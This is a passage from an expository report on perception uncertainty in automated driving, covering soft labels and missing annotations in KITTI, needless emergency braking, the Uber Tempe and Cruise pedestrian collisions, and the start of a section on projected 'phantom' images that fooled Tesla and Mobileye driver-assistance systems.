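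The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about predicted votes. A model had generated the labels for one of the two digit collections, and the human majority disagreed with them on about a third of the images. Schwirten and colleagues used a model made specifically to predict annotators' answers, so it should do better, but its errors would directly affect the ambiguity scores.

The evidence that soft labels help is weaker for detectors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on soft labels and report only slight improvements in calibration and in agreement with the annotators. They attribute this to loss functions designed for single labels. A detector also has to find objects and choose among hundreds of overlapping boxes, and soft class labels don't help with either task.

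### Missing pedestrians in KITTI

In an earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had annotators search the images in KITTI, a German driving dataset, again for people. For each bounding box, eleven annotators answered the question "Is the object a real human?" and eleven said what the figure was doing. Where answers diverged, the group collected more answers. The soft label for "pedestrian" is the share who saw a real human multiplied by the share who saw someone standing, walking or running, so shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

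The group compared the new annotations with the original ones on 1,497 images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 384 errors among figures that were at least 25 pixels tall, had a soft label of at least 0.5, and were outside the regions KITTI marks as "don't care". The original annotations had no box for the pedestrian in 228 cases and a badly placed box in 156. The group estimates that the original labels missed or misplaced between 18% and 49% of pedestrians, depending on how small and how disputed a figure can be and still count, and on whether the "don't care" regions are included.

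Raising the required soft label from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the number of missing pedestrians from 228 to 97. More than half of the 228 were therefore people the annotators had some doubt about. The number of badly placed boxes fell less, from 156 to 109. Ambiguous figures seem especially likely to have no label at all. Because of these unintended omissions, a detector trained on the dataset may learn to treat such figures as background, which is also a drawback of pruning.

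The 2026 study extended the work to all of KITTI's published training images and to three other datasets, with 5,000 hours of annotation and at least eleven votes per object. The number of labelled pedestrians in KITTI rose from 4,487 to 7,381. Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, had been much more complete, and its total object count rose by only 5%. Missing boxes far outnumbered wrong classes in every dataset. In KITTI, missing boxes equalled 57% of the original number of objects, compared with 2.6% for wrong classes. However, most of KITTI's missing boxes were in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators had deliberately left unlabelled.

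These omissions affect both training and testing. Penquitt and colleagues tested RT-DETR, a detector tuned on KITTI's original labels. Its average precision (a standard score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) was 78.5 against those labels but 27.3 against the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes class names as text and was not tuned on KITTI, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the corrected ones. The tuned detector had apparently learned which people and cars KITTI's annotators tended to leave out.

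Soft labels have errors too. In the 2025 study, the 95% confidence interval around a label based on eleven votes was 0.41 wide on average. The full procedure, with about 48 answers per box, narrowed it to 0.24. The cheapest method, which asked eleven people "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that poor relabelling can add more errors than it removes.

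The wording of the task can also shift the votes. In the 2026 study, annotators saw a proposed class with each box, and on some datasets they accepted it too readily. For kitchen objects in everyday photographs, the average share of votes for the proposed class was 0.90 with the suggestion and 0.73 without it. The effect was small on Cityscapes and absent on KITTI.

Multiplying the two answers causes another problem for driving. A soft label of 0.5 for "pedestrian" could describe either a blurred shape that half the annotators took for a standing person or an obvious person who half of them thought was riding a scooter. The second is certainly someone the vehicle must avoid, but that can't be seen from the single number. Keeping the two answers separate would preserve this information without extra annotation.

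### Whether detectors hesitate where people do

Researchers can also use the votes to check whether a model trained in the usual way is uncertain about the same objects as people are. Penquitt and colleagues compared six detectors with the annotators using the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must move between classes to turn one distribution into the other. If 60% of annotators choose person and 40% choose rider, while a detector assigns 95% and 5%, the distance is 35%. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the detectors' average distances for correctly located objects ranged from 25% to 75%.

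Some difference between detectors and annotators is unavoidable, since two groups of people would not vote identically either. On another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, annotators who were shown a suggested class differed from those who were not by about 0.1, while the detectors differed from the annotators by 0.26 to 0.63. One detector tuned on KITTI came as close as people do on that dataset, at 0.09, but only for the objects it found, and it missed most of the corrected set. Across the detectors and datasets, average precision had practically no correlation with closeness to the human votes, so choosing the detector with the best benchmark score does not help to find one that is uncertain about the same objects as people are.

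A second test used models that label a whole image instead of locating objects in it. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight such classifiers on facial expressions and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested them on 3,572 faces with up to ten human votes each and 10,000 photographs with about 51 votes each. They measured the spread of the human votes and the classifier's uncertainty for each image, then compared the two with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when both put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

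| Images | Correlation of single-model uncertainty with human disagreement | Images on which people divided but all eight models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.41 to 0.55 | 33.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.24 to 0.35 | 50.4% |

The right-hand column overstates the mismatch. Singh and Pakrashi count an image as divided if even one of the 51 annotators dissents, so one accidental response could be enough. The correlations are better evidence because they use the full spread of votes. They are positive but too weak to identify disputed images reliably. The eight models agreed on 93% of the photographs on which people were unanimous and 78% of those on which they were not, so agreement among models is a poor indicator of ambiguity. A high confidence threshold did not help much either, since many disputed images scored above it.

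None of these were driving scenes, and all eight models had learned from single labels. Singh and Pakrashi consider the result an expected consequence of this training, which gives a model no information about where annotators differed. The correlations were higher for faces, where the training labels came from majority votes. The correlations do not show how a pedestrian detector trained on soft labels would behave.

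It is also debatable whether a model's uncertainty ought to match people's. People disagreed about 5,044 photographs on which all eight models agreed, and the models chose the wrong class on only eight of them. The accepted labels justified the models' confidence, even if it didn't resemble the human vote. A figure on the road is either a person or not, and a well-calibrated score should reflect how often similar-looking figures turn out to be people. Human votes only estimate this frequency, and they are most useful when nobody can establish afterwards what the object was, for example from later frames or lidar. On the face images, where an expression may have no single correct label, the models' unanimous answer differed from the majority vote on 103 of the 1,195 images that divided people but not the models.

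### A poster on which everyone agrees

Suppose ten annotators see the bus from the first section at forty metres in daylight, and all ten answer "no" when asked whether the printed actor is a human being. The ambiguity is 0, the same as for a real passenger at the bus stop when all ten answer "yes", so pruning would leave both in the training data. The actor's soft label for "person" is also 0, the same as an ordinary label, so either label would train a detector to treat the poster as background.

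Soft labels therefore cannot train a detector to give this poster an uncertain score. The annotators are certain that the pictured actor is not a person, so a detector that matched them perfectly would give him a person score near 0. A detector that scores him 0.97 lacks either the examples or the visual cues to tell printed people from real ones. Any warning that its score is unreliable would have to come from another method, such as comparing several copies of the network.

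Many posters may never receive a soft label. In both KITTI studies, annotators began by marking things that could belong to the listed classes, and they have no reason to mark an obviously printed figure. If one of them marks it anyway in the 2026 study, the later annotators can choose one of the dataset's classes or "can't solve". "Can't solve" covers both unrecognisable blurs and clear objects that belong to no class, so the votes for a blurred pedestrian and a sharp poster could look alike. The researchers left objects labelled "can't solve" out of the corrected set.

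Soft labels are more useful when the same bus is 150 metres away. At that distance, five annotators might answer "yes", three "no" and two "cannot tell". The ambiguity is 0.8, so the pruning rule would discard the image. If the vote were used as a soft label instead, the detector would learn to give such figures a score of about 0.6. From closer images with unanimous votes, it would learn to lower the score as the printed edges become visible. The planner could then slow down slightly early on and speed up again once the score falls. This would require a training set with enough posters at both distances.

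Annotators could also say whether the object is a real person, a picture or reflection of one, or something else, which would be more informative. An object they all called a picture would then be a training example for a separate class, like the one in EuroCity. When they disagreed, their votes would show which of the three answers they were divided between. In the 2026 study, each answer took about two seconds, so eleven answers per object took around 20 seconds and cost roughly 2.5 cents in wages at the €4.50 an hour the group paid.

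## The bus advertisement that caused an emergency stop

Early in 2026, John McDermid, a government adviser and professor of software engineering at the University of York, told The Telegraph that a driverless car had made an emergency stop because of an advertisement on a bus. The advertisement showed life-size images of actors from the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, and the car's software classified them as people in the road.

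Other outlets repeated the story with few further details. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, a summary of The Telegraph's report, adds that nobody reported an injury. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that relayed the Express's version, places the stop on a London street. Neither gives the date, the operator, the car's speed or its sensors, and neither mentions a safety driver. According to Guessing Headlights, McDermid made his comments at the Science Media Centre, which arranges press briefings in London. The centre's own notice, *Driverless taxis coming to London*, lists him as a speaker but does not mention the advertisement.

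The film dates from 2015, and studios usually advertise a film around its release, so the stop could be about ten years old, although an old advertisement can stay on a bus for years. The headline at Guessing Headlights names Waymo as the operator, but the article acknowledges that McDermid did not. The film's date makes Waymo less likely, because the company told The National, for *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads?* (2026), that it had been driving in London since late 2025. If the car was Waymo's and the street was in London, the bus was advertising a ten-year-old film. Several other companies were testing in the city by March 2026, so the operator remains unknown.

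A similar report from Australia names the make of car. EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) describes a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, that kept stopping for a radio presenter pictured on a bus. The system apparently classified him as a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus. The report is based on a single tweet. Both stories are plausible, given that Braun and colleagues found pictures of people among a detector's most confident errors. But two anecdotes are not enough to estimate how often cars brake for posters, especially current cars.

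To trigger an emergency stop, the software must have classified the actors as pedestrians and also placed them in the car's path or predicted that they would step into it. Cars routinely pass people on pavements without braking. On a narrow street, the side of a parked bus may be less than a metre from the path of a passing car, so a small error in position could have put the figures in the car's path.

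### What a needless stop can cost

According to Guessing Headlights, McDermid is concerned that such a stop surprises the drivers behind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several vehicles for unexpected braking, with different results.

NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation in February 2022, after drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly with cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 1,182 complaints to the agency. Combining these with Tesla's own records and removing duplicates gave 25,900 incidents. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunshine and shadows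 on the road. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries. It recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

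The absence of crashes suggests that brief slowing on a highway is safe, but it is weaker evidence that emergency stops by driverless cars are. The Teslas did not come to a complete stop, and their drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator, whereas a driverless car has nobody at the controls to do this.

Automatic emergency braking, which acts when a car's sensors detect an imminent collision, can activate needlessly. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of this problem in 295,125 Hondas. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025), investigators had reviewed 475 reports. Three described a crash, and two of those alleged an injury. Honda replied that some customers might have misunderstood the system's limits and that its dealers could not reproduce the fault.

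All of the reports about Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were of crashes. NHTSA counted four crashes and three injuries in an investigation of sudden braking and rear-end collisions. Zoox recalled 258 driving systems in March 2025, after updating their software. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), Zoox said its software "may have reacted overcautiously" to a cyclist in or near a crosswalk when the light had just turned green. The NHTSA (2025) recall notice describes another trigger, a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind. Braking hard in that situation endangers the motorcyclist the system has detected.

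A collision in Gothenburg shows how little time a following driver may have to react. On 25 May 2026, a self-driving bus on its first day with passengers braked from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises the operator's investigation. The tram was travelling at 28 km/h about 12 metres behind the bus, a gap of a second and a half, and hit it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, though passengers went to emergency care for checks. The braking may have been necessary, because an oncoming tour bus was passing close to the centre line. The operator thought the tram had probably been following too closely, but that the hard braking might have disrupted traffic.

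Passengers can also fall or hit a seat during a hard stop, even if nothing hits the vehicle from behind. Drivers who experience repeated false alarms may switch the system off. If that system is automatic emergency braking, rather than a convenience like cruise control, they lose protection in a real emergency. NHTSA's Tesla report does not count drivers who switched a system off because of false alarms.

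### Why an unsure system still brakes

In the first section's example, hitting a pedestrian cost 100 times as much as a needless stop, so a car that could only drive on or brake hard had to brake above a probability of about 1%. More generally, if p is the probability that a person is in the car's path, H the cost of hitting that person and S the cost of a needless stop, the car should brake when

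p > S / (S + H)

This assumes that braking would prevent the collision and driving on would cause it. If a collision is counted as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The table gives the expected losses at that ratio, with a needless stop counted as 1.

| Probability of a person in the path | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of braking hard |
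|---|---|---|
| 97% | 970 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.998 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.9995 |

The car brakes in every row except the last, so it would still make the emergency stop with a detector that gave the printed actor a 50% or even a 5% chance of being a person, instead of 97%.

The ratio is a judgement about harm, but the Honda reports provide a rough check on its size. The 475 reports include three crashes, or about one per 158 reports. If a typical rear-end crash does a sixth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian, and stops without a crash do almost none, the ratio is about 950 to 1. Drivers are probably more likely to report a crash than a stop without one, which would make the true ratio higher.

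The harm from stopping also depends on the traffic behind. Suppose a motorcyclist is following so closely that a hard stop has a 5% chance of causing a collision half as harmful as hitting a pedestrian. S is then 2.5% of H, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2.4%. A planner with one fixed threshold can't adjust for this. NHTSA made a similar point about Zoox, in a passage quoted by Carscoops, calling the risk "particularly acute" for road users behind the vehicle, who cannot anticipate the braking.

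### Slowing down to look again

A car often has time to slow gently before it must choose between driving on and braking hard. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop. If it first detects the actor at 40 metres, it has 21 metres, or a second and a half, before it must commit to an emergency stop. If it detects him at 80 metres instead, it can slow gently at 1.5 metres per second squared. By the 40-metre point, it has observed him for 3.6 seconds and slowed to 31 km/h, and it can stop within another 9 metres.

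The cost of this third option can be added to the earlier calculation. Suppose slowing needlessly costs 0.05, compared with 1 for a needless hard stop. A second look identifies nine posters in ten, and the car brakes hard for the tenth. Let e be the chance that the second look wrongly identifies a real person as a poster, so that the car drives on and hits them. The expected cost of slowing to look again is

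(1 − p) × (0.05 + 0.1) + p × e × 1,000

Comparing this with the other two options gives a range of probabilities in which slowing is the best choice.

| Chance that the second look dismisses a real person | Slowing is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015% and 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% and 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.015% and 8% |

Now the detector's uncertainty changes what the car does. With the most reliable second look, the car slows down and collects more evidence when the actor scores 50%, but still brakes hard at 97%. A less reliable second look puts more real pedestrians at risk, so it narrows the range of scores at which the car should slow down instead of braking hard. If it dismisses one real person in a hundred, the car should brake hard at 50% as well.

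These figures are invented. A real planner has many more options, such as changing lane or moving a little further from the bus, and it chooses again several times a second, but the dependence on e would remain. Graded responses are useful when the next observation can separate people from posters very reliably, and they help little when the extra frames only repeat the first image.

### Evidence strong enough to keep driving

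The car can drive past the actor at normal speed only if the probability that the actor is a person is below the threshold. Starting from 50%, that takes evidence that a poster is about 1,000 times more likely to produce than a person. Suppose lidar finds a flat surface for 99% of posters and 1% of real people. A flat reading would reduce the probability from 50% to 1%, which is still ten times the threshold. A second, independent cue of the same strength would reduce it to 0.01%.

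The cues may not be independent, however. If the second cue is that the figure stays fixed to the bus from frame to frame, a passenger leaning against a stationary bus could satisfy both. Among figures that already look flat, staying fixed to the bus might be only five times more likely for a poster than for a person. The probability that the figure is a person would then fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the car would still brake if it had no gentler option.

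Engineers also have to establish that such small probabilities are correct. Kängsepp and Kull calibrated part of their perception system with isotonic regression, which adjusts a model's outputs to match the frequencies in a separate set of examples. Because the method is unreliable for very low probabilities, they set the minimum output at 1 divided by the number of examples. With 500 examples, the minimum would be 0.2%, so a planner with a 0.1% threshold and no gentler option would brake every time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 dismissed figures is a real person, engineers would need to test about 3,000 such figures without a mistake. These would have to include difficult cases, such as passengers leaning against buses.

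Some planners already use uncertainty from perception. Kängsepp and Kull describe methods that score each possible path and can account for uncertainty about the vehicle's location and surroundings. Other methods divide the road into a grid and keep a safety distance from occupied cells. They think planning methods are increasingly able to use such information but have not fully adapted to it. Their experiments test whether the probabilities are calibrated, which is a precondition for better driving, but do not measure whether driving improves.

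### The price of extra caution

Slowing down does less harm than an emergency stop, but according to the table above, a car should slow down even when an object has only a 0.015% chance of being a person. Many objects on a city street have at least that chance, and a car that slowed for all of them would obstruct traffic and might provoke drivers behind it into overtaking.

Even a road with no detected objects can exceed a low threshold. Kängsepp and Kull's system divides the ground into half-metre squares and gives each a probability of containing part of a pedestrian. A lane 3.5 metres wide has 840 such squares in its first 60 metres. If each had a probability of one in 100,000, perhaps because of fog, the total would be 0.84%. Kängsepp and Kull assume a pedestrian covers five squares, and dividing by five gives about 0.17%. If that exceeded the threshold, a planner that could only drive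 on or brake hard would stop on an apparently empty road and stay stopped. Deciding how much to slow down instead again means weighing risk against delay.

Cautious driving is already visible in London. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Wolmar has long been sceptical of the technology, and he describes a single encounter. By contrast, a road-safety specialist who rode in a Waymo in Atlanta told The National that it was "courteous and confident, not hesitant".

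Guessing Headlights blames regulators for overcautious cars, arguing that criticism of Waymo's behaviour around American school buses pushed engineers to accept more false positives to reduce false negatives. The incentive is real, but the London stop is poor evidence for it, since the operator is unknown and the event may predate that criticism by a decade. Long before the criticism, test cars were already braking needlessly. Prospect's *The driverless car delusion*, written when Google still ran its own test fleet, describes cars that stopped suddenly for objects such as a plastic bag, which led to several rear-end collisions.

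Engineers can reduce needless stops by making the planner wait for more evidence before it brakes, but it cannot wait long. In the example at 50 km/h, the car must decide whether to brake by the time it is about 19 metres from the figure. If it waits half a second longer and the figure is a person, it hits them at about 38 km/h.

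## The Tempe collision and the pedestrian who changed class

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. This was the opposite of the failure in the bus advertisement case, where a car stopped for pictures of people.

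The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the event in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with cameras, radar and lidar. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The SUV was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the median on its left. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view, but there was no crosswalk.

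The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. Herzberg was within this label space, because someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian under the usual annotation rule. But such a person's outline doesn't resemble that of a typical walker or rider.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. The left lane is the one next to the SUV's.

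| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
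| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths entered the SUV's lane. The software then planned to steer right around the object, which was the direction Herzberg was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the software detected an emergency.

The system then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The operator had just looked up after looking down for about five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The SUV had slowed by a few miles per hour only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

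### A track that kept starting again

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its class and location. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then had only one position, from which it could not calculate a speed or direction.

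The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that one would cross if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian and measured their movement, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

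Her earlier positions contained enough information to predict the collision. The NTSB places her about 3 metres from the median at first detection and just inside the left lane 1.7 seconds later. Based on the lane widths, that second position is about 6 metres from the median. At the same speed, she would be about 13 metres from the median, inside the SUV's lane, when the SUV arrived 3.9 seconds later. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures, and a real tracker has to work with noisy measurements, but it does not require knowing what the object is.

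Even keeping the history might not have been enough. The software classified Herzberg continuously as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. The timeline lists only changes, so her predicted path apparently stayed in the left lane for a full second while she walked nearly 2 metres sideways. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her movement.

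Uber could have foreseen that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Uber also used motorised dummies to train operators for such crossings. Yet the software's design did not consider these pedestrians, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation.

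### What an uncertain output would have carried forward

A detector could have reported a probability for each class and kept a single track as those probabilities changed. The planner would then need the chance that the object enters the SUV's lane:

P(enters lane) = Σ P(class) × P(enters lane | class, track)

The sum runs over the four classes. The last term is the chance that an object of that class, with the movement recorded so far, will continue into the lane. The NTSB's timeline gives the chosen class at each moment but not the class scores, so the figures below are invented. They describe the object 2.6 seconds before impact, after three seconds of sideways movement.

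| Class | Probability of the class | Chance of entering the lane, given the class and track | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Vehicle | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Other | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The total is 42%, far above the fraction of a percent at which braking was the better choice in the earlier calculation. The planner could start slowing the car even though "pedestrian" is the least likely class.

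In this example, the continuous track matters more than the distribution over classes. If the software had kept the track but reported only "bicycle", the chance would be 50%, and with only "vehicle" it would still be 10%. If it had kept the distribution but discarded the track, it would have had no sideways movement to extrapolate. For all four classes, it would have wrongly predicted that the object would stay still or move along the left lane.

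The distribution could still help preserve the track. Suppose the score for "vehicle" falls from 41% to 39% while the score for "other" rises from 39% to 41%. The evidence has hardly changed, but software that reports only the top class switches from "vehicle" to "other", and Uber's design treated the object as new after every such switch. Software that used the full distribution would slightly adjust the predicted path. This assumes the scores were close. If the detector was highly confident in each successive wrong class, its distribution would have been nearly as misleading as a single label.

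### Whether it would have prevented the death

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, it could brake without the one-second delay. At the speeds the NTSB reported, the SUV could have stopped within those limits if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds. A correct prediction before that point would have avoided both the collision and the one-second delay.

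After the deadline, the braking limits mattered as much as the delay. The next table gives estimates of what would have happened if the SUV had braked as soon as the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. The estimates ignore the time the brakes take to respond.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None, as happened | 39 mph |
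| Within Uber's limits | 35 mph |
| Same maximum, with the faster build-up Uber later allowed | 25 mph |
| The SUV's full braking at once | Stops at about the point of impact |

Removing only the delay would therefore have achieved little, but also letting the braking force build up faster would have reduced the impact energy by more than half.

Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test vehicles 25 times in the preceding 18 months, although the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to needless braking. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. It relied on the operator to intervene, but did not alert her when the delay began.

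The operator was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. It puts the latest time to begin full braking at about two seconds before impact. That seems conservative, because the SUV needed 2.1 seconds to stop but would have covered the same distance in about half that time at a steady 44 mph.

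The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the death. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

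The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Green disputes that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that dozens of uneventful trips along the route inevitably made the operator less vigilant, so she should not have been named as the probable cause while Uber was only a contributor. The NTSB itself says people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, so it is hard to defend a design that depends on them to do it.

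Uber's simulation is the closest thing to a direct test of better tracking. The company ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the new software also correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, and NTSB notes that it contained other changes. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped if her classification had kept changing.

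A continuous track would probably have saved Herzberg if the planner had also allowed for a bicycle or an unknown object moving across the road. Uncertain class scores would probably not have been enough on their own. Even with the same flawed classifications, an attentive operator or the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which had been disabled, could have prevented the death.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

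On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost track of a pedestrian it had at first classified correctly. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her first and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from Exponent's partly redacted review.

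Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises Exponent as finding that the Cruise car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That was true as the car approached, but Koopman's timeline shows that the software stopped tracking her 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her and then classified her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when immediate braking would still have avoided the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

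The car braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, without identifying what occupied it. Its designers had assumed that such an object might be a vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, but the car needed more information for what it had to do next.

The pedestrian was now under the car, mostly hidden from its lidar. The collision software wrongly identified a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after one. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body and the software treated the slipping as a fault in the vehicle's motion. She survived with serious injuries.

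After the collision, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that a car could try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground, when it should have stayed where it was.

Koopman thinks a car should not "forget" a pedestrian whom another car has just hit a few feet away. When the sensors no longer detect someone, a tracker can keep the person in its model and widen the area where they might be. In the Cruise collision, that area would soon have included the space in front of the car and, after the impact, the space beneath it. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it.

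### Avoiding an object without classifying it

Both cars had a way to avoid objects they could not identify, but it took effect only when the pedestrian was already in or entering their lane. Uber's software treated an "other" object as stationary, so it planned around Herzberg's current position without accounting for her movement. Cruise's software responded to occupied space a quarter of a second before impact.

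To avoid an object earlier, the system must estimate the object's motion without relying on its class. A tracker can estimate each object's position and velocity before the class is settled. Alternatively, software can divide the road into a grid and estimate which way the contents of each occupied cell are moving. The system can then use the class to refine its forecast, for instance by allowing that a pedestrian may stop suddenly or that a bicycle can turn only gradually.

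When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software used all of an object's previous positions even if the object's class had changed. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it could brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it could not avoid. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased. But Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

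More recent designs, such as the one Waymo described in 2025, pass on embeddings as well as class names. An embedding can change gradually as evidence accumulates, which could make the forecast less sensitive to a change in the most likely class. The benefit still depends on how the software links detections over time. If a tracker did not link a "bicycle" in one frame to a "vehicle" in the previous one, it would lose the object's history, however detailed the embeddings were.

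Basing avoidance on occupied space would also reduce the risk of braking for a poster, since a picture of an actor takes up no room beyond the side of the bus. Some needless braking would remain, because a plastic bag blowing across a lane has a position, a size and a velocity, much like a small animal or a child's ball, and the car can safely ignore it only if the software can identify it. NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise vehicles, without judging whether each was appropriate, and Cruise issued another recall in August 2024 for unexpected braking.

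## Projected pedestrians and road signs on billboards

When researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla, the car braked. A car that responds only to occupied space should have driven through the image, because a projection takes up no space. In addition to cameras, the Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which don't rely on an object's appearance.

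### Systems that reacted to projections

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn the driver or take over part of the driving. They tested the Mobileye 630, which alerts the driver, and the system in Tesla's Model X, with two generations of its computer hardware. They use "phantom" to mean a projected or displayed image that such a system treats as a real object.

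| System | Image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model X | Pedestrian projected on the road | The car braked from 18 to 14 mph |
| Tesla Model X | Projected car | The system classified it as a real car |
| Tesla Model X | Stop sign shown for a fraction of a second in a video advertisement | Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road |
| Mobileye 630 | Road sign, either projected or in a video advertisement | The system gave a false notification |

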